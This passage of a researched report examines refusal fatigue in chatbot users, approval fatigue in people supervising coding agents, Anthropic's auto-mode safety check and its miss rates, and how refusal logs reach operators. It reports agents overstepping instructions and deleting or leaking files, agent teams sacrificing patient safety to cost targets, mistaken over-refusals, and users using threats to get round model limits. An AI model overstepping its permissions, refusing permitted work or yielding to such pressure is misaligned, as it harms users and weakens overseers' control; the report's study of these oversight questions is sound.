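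Losing patience may explain part of this small-scale effect, but it can't explain all of it. Participants couldn't know at their first two refusals whether more were coming. If only the number of earlier refusals mattered, people who saw four should have rated the first two about as highly as the other group did, at 1.91. The last two would then have had to average 0.91 for the overall average to be 1.41, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the shorter gaps between refusals or a chance difference between the groups.

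The reasons also became repetitive. People with two refusals saw each of the two reasons once, and people with four saw each twice. A reason that seemed thoughtful at first may look like a stock phrase when repeated. The experiment can't show whether refusing less often or giving more specific reasons would have kept satisfaction up.

Dissatisfaction with the refusals didn't spread to the rest of the system. At the end, participants rated the AI on 13 points, including trustworthiness, competence, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups. Average satisfaction over all 18 responses was slightly lower among people who saw two explained refusals (3.21) than among those who saw none (3.38). The two refusals account for that entire gap, because replacing two responses rated 3.38 with two rated 1.91 lowers the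 average of 18 responses by 0.16, the difference Nahar and colleagues found.

Refusals didn't improve people's view of the other answers either. Participants whose AI sometimes said it didn't know judged its other answers no more accurate, and the AI no more confident in them, than participants whose AI never refused. They also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. So they seem to have seen each refusal as a failure to answer one question rather than as a sign of a careful AI, which would have made its other answers more believable.

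One group differed from these averages. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire measuring their "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Those who scored high rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. In an exploratory analysis, they also viewed refusals in general more negatively after seeing four than after seeing two. Yet they were worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so they may have needed the AI's caution most.

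In this experiment, the questions were unobjectionable, and the AI refused only by claiming not to know the answers. Pasch's results suggest that people would have disliked ethical refusals more. Participants also had no task to finish and couldn't rephrase a question, challenge a refusal or leave for another chatbot. With those options, the ones who saw four refusals might have behaved very differently from the ones who saw two, even though both groups rated the system the same.

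Participants saw many refusals in a short time. In the groups that saw four, refusals made up 22% of the responses. Nahar and colleagues took that rate from a test of one model on harmless prompts. Real users see far fewer refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that they made up about 2.5% of sampled responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, two large public collections of chatbot conversations. At a rate of 1%, someone who makes ten requests each working day would see four refusals in about two months, whereas participants typically finished the experiment in under 17 minutes. Four refusals in such a short time may be more irritating than four spread over two months, but the experiment can't show how people react after 50.

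Most importantly, no participant faced a justified refusal that they could heed or ignore. Ratings of explained refusals might have fallen because people stopped reading the reasons, which would be an early sign of fatigue. But people might equally have read the reasons in full and found them less satisfying the second time.

### What people do after a refusal

Models may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this inconsistency as a natural experiment. The study took conversations with 15 models from LMSYS and WildChat, compared users who had sent very similar prompts, and checked whether they sent another message after the model's first response. It covered only prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, since models rarely refuse anything else.

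Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 cases, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The size of the effect depended on the users as well as the model. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced that share by 7.6 points in one sample of WildChat conversations and 2.9 in another.

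Simply comparing users who were refused with those who got an answer would often have exaggerated the effect of refusals on whether users continued. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses, so an operator who looks only at raw logs could blame refusals for losing users who would have left anyway.

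Across three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024, the effect of a refusal fell from 17 points to 13 and then to 10. This decline does not show that users were getting used to refusals, because the versions had different users and refused at different rates, and the margins of error overlap. Kireyev also looked only at the first response in each conversation and did not compare a user's first refusal with later ones.

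Among people who did write again after a refusal, persistence was the norm. Kireyev used another AI model to classify 3,046 of these follow-up messages:

- About 58% repeated or rephrased the request.
- Another 20% pressed harder, for example with manipulation, threats or other attempts to get round the model's limits. After an answer, only 6.5% of follow-up messages did this.
- About 10% changed the subject.
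- About 8% complained without trying again.

These percentages leave out most of the people whose requests the model refused. The 3,046 messages came from roughly 22,000 conversations that began with a refusal, so about six in seven ended at the refusal. Many would have ended anyway, since only about four in ten users continued after one version of GPT-4 answered them.

A user who ends a conversation after a refusal may have accepted it, given up in frustration, gone to another system or tried again in a new conversation. In Kireyev's three largest sets of conversations, both prompts came from the same internet address in about four fifths of the closely matched pairs of one refused and one answered prompt. Many users were evidently sending nearly the same prompt more than once, so some apparent departures were probably retries.

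The 58% figure for people who tried again is just as hard to interpret, because Kireyev did not judge whether the refusals were justified or whether people had fixed what was wrong with their requests. In the conversations with one version of GPT-3.5, 78% of follow-up messages either retried the request or pressed harder. In a spot check of one type of retry from those conversations, the model often produced what it had just refused. Users who see this repeatedly would have good reason to try again after a refusal instead of treating it as a warning.

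The users in these collections are also unusual. Both collections came from free research websites that attract enthusiasts and people testing the models' limits. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025. Office workers whose employer pays for an assistant may be less likely to threaten it and less able to stop using it.

Users rarely comment on refusals, so it is hard to tell from logs why they react as they do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that people mostly gave feedback after unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals. Motives are easier to learn from interviews. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced refusals, and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

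Several users felt misread or abandoned. One mentioned in passing that alcohol made them more tired as they got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. The user stopped feeling that it was on their side and began to wonder what might happen to the information they had shared. Another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which offered some guidance but couldn't go as deep as they wanted. A third came to accept that the chatbot was only trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help.

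A fourth user got angry when ChatGPT refused and told them to seek help, but later thought it had been right and wished they had listened sooner. The refusal would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey that day or in a log of the conversation. This user lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, but others in the study were in circumstances that made the usual advice to call a crisis line or see a doctor useless or even threatening to them. They might have ignored that advice even if they had rarely heard it.

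The survey also offers weak evidence that opinions of refusals improve with time. Participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.5 for the first few hours and 4.1 for the longer term. But participants were predicting how refusals would affect other people, the descriptions came mostly from complaints posted online, and the sample was small and self-selected. Tang and colleagues can show that people sometimes change their minds about a refusal, but not how often.

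### Switching to another system

Researchers can't tell from one chatbot's log how many users took a refused request elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this indirectly using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They built a discrete-choice model, which uses people's choices to estimate how much they value different features, then predicts what they would choose in other circumstances. The features included the quality of a chatbot's answers and the chance that it would refuse.

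Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open models, but they also refused more often. This let weaker open models compete on risky prompts, because many users prefer a weaker model's answer to a stronger model's refusal. Kireyev and Vitorino found that if every model had to follow the same rules on refusals, open models could lose this advantage and the market could become more concentrated.

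These market shares are predictions, not observations of people switching. Voters on LMArena see two answers at once and lose nothing by preferring one. Switching assistants can mean paying for another one, moving documents or breaking an employer's rules. However, people can keep their usual assistant and take only the refused requests elsewhere with little trouble. Some products change models automatically, as with Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5, so the user makes no decision.

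Selective switching could make an assistant's remaining refusals less reliable. In the earlier example, 47% of the assistant's refusals were justified. If users learn to take half of the bad requests to a more permissive system, that share falls to 31%, even though the assistant hasn't changed, because it makes half as many justified refusals and just as many mistaken ones. Users who tracked its record would then have less reason to heed it, which might encourage more switching.

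The share would stay at 47% if people also stopped bringing the assistant half of the harmless requests it would have mistakenly refused. Which case is more realistic depends on who switches. A nurse tired of refusals over painkiller doses may take all dosing questions to a different chatbot, which removes mistaken refusals. A colleague who wants to backdate notes may also take those requests elsewhere, which removes justified refusals.

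Some people may stop asking. Kireyev and Vitorino's model allows for this because it covers the decision to send a risky prompt as well as the choice between responses. Logs don't record the questions these people never send. When someone drops a bad request because they expect a refusal, the assistant has prevented harm without refusing anything, but a patient may be worse off if a nurse stops asking about doses.

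### Do people stop learning from refusals?

None of these studies followed the same people from a series of mistaken refusals to a justified one. A direct test would measure how often the clinic's staff labelled a late note correctly after a justified refusal, once in the assistant's first week and again after a month of mistaken refusals. A similar clinic whose assistant had made few mistakes would serve as a control.

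Researchers could run a weaker test on existing logs. In Kireyev's largest set of WildChat conversations, 93% came from internet addresses that appeared more than once, so researchers could follow many of the same users over time. The model's refusal rate in that set rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Researchers could judge which refusals were justified and check whether users became more likely to persist after them as refusals became more common. The logs wouldn't show what people did after closing the chat.

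Such a test would need to consider both whether people learn from refusals and what they learn. One long-term user told Tang and colleagues that they preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because a blunt refusal made it clear that something they had written had triggered the system. The gentle replies bothered the user more over time, as they began to notice stock phrases in otherwise supportive messages. This is only one person's preference, but it is the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found among people who saw each type of reply once. Repeated exposure might change which refusals people prefer as well as how much they dislike them.

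That user still paid attention to refusals, but read them as clues to how the system worked. Mistaken refusals over words like "overdose" teach people to do this. Staff who have learned this habit may respond to the refusal to backdate a note by looking for the word that triggered it. They would miss the warning despite reading the refusal carefully. Experiments that measured only attention, such as those on habituation to security warnings, would not detect this problem.

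Research on other kinds of AI warnings has the same gap. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested notices that alert chatbot users to risks during a conversation, and concluded that longer field studies are needed to establish whether people keep paying attention to useful notices after the novelty wears off.

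## Do people who supervise AI agents stop reading the agents' requests?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, editing them and running commands on the user's computer. Coding agents, which write and test software, often pause before a step and ask the user for permission. Unlike an objection, this request doesn't imply that anything is wrong.

Permission requests are still relevant to refusal fatigue because, like refusals, they interrupt people's work and leave them to judge whether an action should go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If people can approve a clearly dangerous command this way, they might also miss a justified objection, especially one that looks like a routine request. If the clinic's assistant asked permission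 for every record it edited, and raised its concern about a backdated note in the fortieth request of the day, the receptionist might approve that request out of habit.

Approval fatigue is probably a worse problem than refusal fatigue, though. Approving a request takes one click and lets the work continue, while getting around a refusal takes some effort. Permission requests are also far more common than refusals, and some developers answer dozens or hundreds a day.

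### One dangerous command

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, its coding agent, on a project created for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

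Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little to the check. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

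Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved. If they had kept to the early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143. Testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may already have had a habit of approving everything in their own work, which would be longer-term fatigue. Others may not have recognised the danger or may not have cared.

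Even the decline might not be due to fatigue. Testers who approve requests without reading them get through more requests than careful ones, so long sessions may have had a larger share of careless testers. If careful readers made up 17% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early and 5% of those who saw it late, the block rate would fall by the same amount without anyone becoming less careful. Placing the command at random within sessions of a fixed length would rule this out, but Anthropic does not say it did this.

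The later commands were probably not harder to recognise, because the automated check did equally well at every stage. But testers who had seen 50 harmless requests had some reason to expect another, so they may have reasonably scrutinised later requests less. They may also have been hurrying to finish. Anthropic didn't vary how often requests appeared or how many were dangerous, so the experiment can't separate these explanations from habituation.

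The testers also had nothing to lose if the agent destroyed the project. This could explain much of the low block rate, but it doesn't explain the decline as easily, because they had nothing to lose at the start either. Knowing that they were being evaluated should, if anything, have made them more careful than usual.

People with something at stake also let harmful actions through. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. When users approved actions manually, 6.3% of these sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions may not be typical.

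Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to announce that auto mode would become the default on several paid plans, so it has a commercial interest in them. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands the check caught, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier article on building auto mode, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote that for people who carefully review every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

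In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests wear people down and that the check is a better solution. Willison also notes that the check missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

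### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. If people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of clearly dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people.

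Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may scrutinise plans more than commands because plans appear less often, which would be consistent with fatigue. But plans also differ from commands in content and timing.

A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users may reject it for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different approach. Most commands are routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a 3% rejection rate could be about right. Commands can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and reading the request carefully doesn't reveal what that code is.

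A plan also appears before the work begins, when users are still deciding what they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Many users seem to see individual commands as the agent's job, and might not read them closely even if requests were rare.

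Developers' reasons for stepping in fit this pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

An experiment on everyday tasks also suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven overstepped the instructions, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

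People in one group decided on every action themselves. In the second group, an AI check allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the user. People in the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Average number of requests | Overstepping requests that users approved |
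|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| AI check, then user | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The first group approved the least, although it should have approved the most if frequent requests were the main reason people approve too much. The comparison with the third group is partly unfair, because its members never saw requests that their own rules had blocked. But even counting those blocks, the third group stopped only 40% of the overstepping actions, compared with 60% for the first. Perhaps people who had set rules felt already protected.

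The test had only 18 requests, too few to wear most people out. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, without random assignment. Some of the overstepping was mild enough that a sensible person might welcome it, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody approved.

The people who decided on every action were clearly reading the requests. They blocked about 60% of the overstepping actions but only 6% of the necessary ones. Each request described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved. This may partly explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers, though the two groups and their tasks were too different to be sure.

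### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Users can also stop answering requests altogether by letting the agent approve its own actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users did this for about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and the next.)

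Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

People's reasons for interrupting agents suggest that interrupting is a poor substitute for checking dangerous commands. The most common reason (32%) was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command can delete a folder before anyone has time to stop it.

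The figures also don't show that individual users changed. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

Other users reduce the number of requests they receive. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed entirely. These habits make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it leaves out people who have stopped answering requests, whether from fatigue or confidence in the agent.

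Turning off requests can lead to damaged or leaked files. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files or were at risk of doing so. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative requests, and some involved both.

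In the 80 cases, automatic approval meant that the agent didn't ask, so users had no request to read. The cases count as fatigue only if the users had turned requests off because they were tired of them. Zhong and colleagues think this is what happens, since users may otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. But one user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A collection of failures also can't show how often automatic approval works well, or whether users would have caught these mistakes if the agent had asked. User review was the least common of the three sources of trouble, as the AI model contributed to 168 reports and the software that connects the model to the computer contributed to 218.

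### Fatigue or sensible delegation?

People may also approve more requests because agents have improved. In an interview with Willison, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, recalled reading every request "extremely carefully" and often saying no when the product was new. With each new model, Wu felt able to delegate more work.

Skipping some requests can be reasonable. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. Even a reader who never misses anything would spend nearly three hours to catch one dangerous command. That is worth the time if the command would wipe out a company's customer records, but not if it would only damage a file that the user can restore in a minute. It therefore makes sense to read the requests that can do a lot of harm and skip those that can do little.

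Many developers say they check an agent's requests more carefully when the risk is greater. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges more carefully, and 82% said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where it can do less damage.

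Anthropic's experiment casts some doubt on these accounts. The testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and they should have blocked far more if people skim routine requests but stop at dangerous ones. People may be more careful when the code is their own, but nobody has run the same test in that setting.

Wu and colleagues also found little sign that developers save their attention for risky actions. Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who reviewed the agent's code carefully. About one developer in five often approved even requests to read passwords or other sensitive files this way. Developers who gave agents more independence were no more likely to use other safeguards to compensate. Those working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved most types of action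 without close review more often than others did.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, and Wu and colleagues caution that approving familiar or low-risk actions without close review can be reasonable.

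None of this establishes fatigue, which requires a decline in how closely people review requests. Wu and colleagues asked about habits at a single point in time. They hypothesize that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leave this for future research.

Salerno and colleagues have some evidence that people become less careful about permission requests over time. A third of the respondents said this had happened to them, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another described approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of a real preference, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to approve similar actions in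 future.

The available products also limit what we can infer from people's choices. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer that users could not see into or control much. Someone who turns off requests under those conditions may do so because the interruptions are intolerable, even if they don't trust the agent.

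The best records of change over time come from a related task, reviewing code that an agent has already written. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to shared software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

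Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results better than justified trust alone, because reviewers who trusted the agents more would still have inspected the code as thoroughly. That argument is weak because comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. The agents were also updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code got better. If it did, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. Even in their latest reviews, the reviewers approved only about 42% of the time, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

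## Does a dismissed refusal still reach someone who can correct its cause?

Refusals can still lead to a correction even if users dismiss every one, as long as someone who can fix the cause reads a record of them. Users can seldom fix it themselves. The operator and the developer can change more, but each sees a different part of the problem.

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Replies in their own conversations | Their own requests |
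| Operator | Replies to all its users, if it keeps them | Standing instructions, work procedures, choice of model |
| Developer | Refusal counts across many operators, and some conversations | The model and its filters |

The developer, which has the most data, doesn't know the checklist exists, and the clinic's manager, who knows it well, has no particular reason to look at refusals.

### What the operator and the developer receive

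Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, lists three ways a refusal can reach a company's software. If one of Anthropic's filters blocks the request, the response carries a label that marks it as a refusal and usually names a policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. If the request fails a validity or copyright check, the software gets an error code. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, with no label to distinguish it from an answer.

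The refusal to backdate a note would probably appear as ordinary text, because it depends on the model's judgement of one request and not on whether the subject is dangerous. The model can use that text to explain exactly what is wrong, but this kind of refusal is the hardest to count. An operator can easily count a filter's blocks but can't tell from the label "cyber" what was wrong with a request, or whether anything was.

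The developer can compare refusals across operators. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for requests that its filters block before the model has written anything, but only in three categories where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity or in a general category, where mistaken blocks are presumably more common. The company evidently tracks its mistakes by category, though it doesn't give the rates. A low volume of mistakes also needn't mean high precision, since a filter that blocks only ten requests a day makes few mistakes in total even if nine of those blocks are wrong.

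The developer usually has to read the conversation to judge whether a refusal was justified, and it may not have permission to read it. When Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions for harm, it used only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data for training and analysis.

### Clusters of refusals

A log of refusals can stay informative after staff stop responding to them, because it still records what staff asked and what the assistant did. In the example with 543 refusals a year, most of them mistaken, 42 concerned record-keeping, and 30 of those were justified. At the assistant's usual rates, that implies about 273 record-keeping requests, so the assistant refused 15% of them, compared with 5% of all other requests. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and anyone with a log of all requests could find it without knowing which refusals were justified.

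The cluster suggests a common cause. The checklist might be generating bad requests, or the assistant might be misreading harmless ones, as it did with the word "overdose". Reading a few of the refusals would usually show which, and either problem is worth fixing. Five refusals picked at random from the whole log would have about a 35% chance of including at least one justified refusal, compared with more than 99% for five from the record-keeping cluster.

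Operators' instructions can also cause clusters of refusals. Anthropic's filters block requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. These refusals usually come from how an operator set up its product, for example with a form that includes a field for the model's private notes. Every user of the product could then get refusals that they did nothing to cause and can't fix. Anthropic tells operators to change the instruction and recommends that they track how often refusals occur to find such problems.

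Outsiders can find clusters without data from the operator or the developer, and without any user taking a refusal seriously or reporting it. Dai and colleagues caught the unannounced rises in refusals about Israel and abortion by repeatedly sending models the same Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image went from 20% to 60% in two weeks. When GPT-4.1 also began refusing more pages about abortion, the researchers sent it some of the requests another 100 times each to check whether this was random variation. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". They concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased.

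### How the pattern gets lost

Many refusals are never counted. A filter's refusal is technically a successful response, and Anthropic warns operators that monitoring based on error rates will miss it. If the clinic filed its notes in a nightly batch, a refused note would come back with the status "succeeded". By contrast, Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek's system often returned refusals as "invalid request" errors, even though the requests were correctly formatted. An engineer who saw that error might search for a bug in the clinic's software.

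Refusals in ordinary text are harder still to count. Dai and colleagues reviewed the first round of responses by hand and compiled separate lists of phrases that indicated a refusal for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. An operator that kept searching for the old model's phrases could see its refusal count fall after an upgrade even if the new model refused just as often. They also found responses that failed to do the task but contained no acknowledgement of this, and excluded them from their refusal rates.

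A complete log may be too long to read. Suppose a product handles a million requests a day and refuses 0.5% of them. Reading the 5,000 refusals at three minutes each would take 250 hours, so the operator would have to sample them or sort them into groups.

Sorting refusals is useful only if the groups help identify the unjustified ones. Filter categories group refusals by subject, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger most of these categories. The reasons that models give can be misleading. In Dai and colleagues' study, about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. One of these refusals concerned a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although the model had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. An operator that sorted refusals by stated reason would have filed this one as a technical limitation.

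Sorting refusals by whether staff dismissed them would be no better. If staff dismissed all 42 record-keeping refusals, a developer that trained its next model on those dismissals could remove the 30 refusals that staff should have heeded.

### Settings that switch models automatically

Some refusals never reach the user because the operator's software retries the request on another model. Anthropic recommends retrying on another Claude model "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user".

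In the simplest setting, "default", Anthropic chooses the second model based on the category of the refusal. For some categories it recommends no second model, and the refusal stands. Operators can instead choose up to three models, which the system tries in order. The system switches models only after a block by a filter. If the model itself declines in ordinary text, as it probably would with the backdated note, the system returns that text as the reply.

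After a switch, the response names the model that answered and includes a marker for the refusal, with its category if it has one. This information goes to the operator's software, and users see it only if the operator displays it. For about the next hour, messages in the same conversation usually go straight to the second model. These add no new marker because no model has refused them. A conversation with ten requests that the first model would have refused might therefore contain only one recorded refusal.

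Anthropic advises operators to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert for a gap between the two counts. This is a sensible way to find users left without an answer, but it isn't designed to find bad requests. If every refusal were justified and the fallback model answered every time, the two counts would match and there would be no alert.

Switching to a second model after a block often loses nothing of value. Anthropic sets its filters according to each model's capability, so a block may mean only that this model shouldn't answer. A less capable model can then help safely, and it may still refuse if the request is bad. Users also see fewer mistaken refusals, which should make fatigue less likely. The switch is a problem when the request was bad and the second model fails to detect this. The user then gets an answer with no sign of trouble, and the only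 warning is in a log that perhaps nobody reads.

### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code stops the agent and returns to manual approval by the user after an automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no interface for asking a person, the process ends instead. Below those limits, the system sends the agent the reason for each block, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent usually manages this without involving the user.

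The check mistakenly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless actions. If these mistakes were independent, the chance that any three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked would be about 1 in 16 million, and 20 mistaken blocks would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate. When a session reaches either limit, the blocks therefore probably have a persistent cause. Either the agent keeps attempting something risky, or the check keeps misjudging the same kind of harmless action. A person should look at the session in both cases, so the rule is useful even when the blocks are wrong.

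The rule won't stop every persistent agent. If each attempt were independent, the check's 17% miss rate would let an agent that overstepped three times get at least one action through about 43% of the time. The rule also returns decisions to the kind of manual review in which Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands. People may pay more attention to an unusual stop than to a routine request, but Anthropic doesn't report how they respond.

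The limits also apply to each session separately. If a faulty instruction in a shared project caused one block in each of 500 sessions, no session would come near the limit, each agent would work around the problem on its own, and only someone who compared sessions would notice it.

Company-wide figures can also be hard to interpret. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reports at least one block in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But if the check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure is therefore consistent with most of its blocks being justified or with nearly all of them being mistaken.

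### Channels for a model's concerns

A model could also raise a concern with someone other than the user. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to express disagreement through avenues that the company, operators and users would endorse. It prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. One of its examples is an agent that discovers during a task that an operator is running a massive financial fraud. Anthropic argues for caution because Claude may lack context, may be the target of deliberate deception, and could repeat the same mistake across many conversations. These are good reasons, but Claude may be reporting the fraud to the people committing it if everyone who sees its objection works for the operator.

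Claude's direct channels to Anthropic are at an early stage. The company promises to "try to develop means by which Claude can flag disagreement with us". It already collects feedback from current models on the constitution and similar documents, and wants to develop more formal mechanisms. It has also committed to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models. This feedback could expose a bad guideline but is unlikely to expose a bad checklist in a clinic, because it concerns how Anthropic trains and treats its models rather than what they encounter at work.

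The constitution doesn't say who at Anthropic reads this feedback. The company appears to have published no figures on how many concerns its models have raised or how many led to a change, but it promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in its system cards. Those reports can reveal that a model refuses too often only if Anthropic's own tests and investigations find the problem.

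### Agents that leave problems to each other

When AI agents work in teams, the first to come across a problem may be an agent assigned to a different task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

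With three of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gaps were 59, 36 and 35 percentage points. With the other two models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

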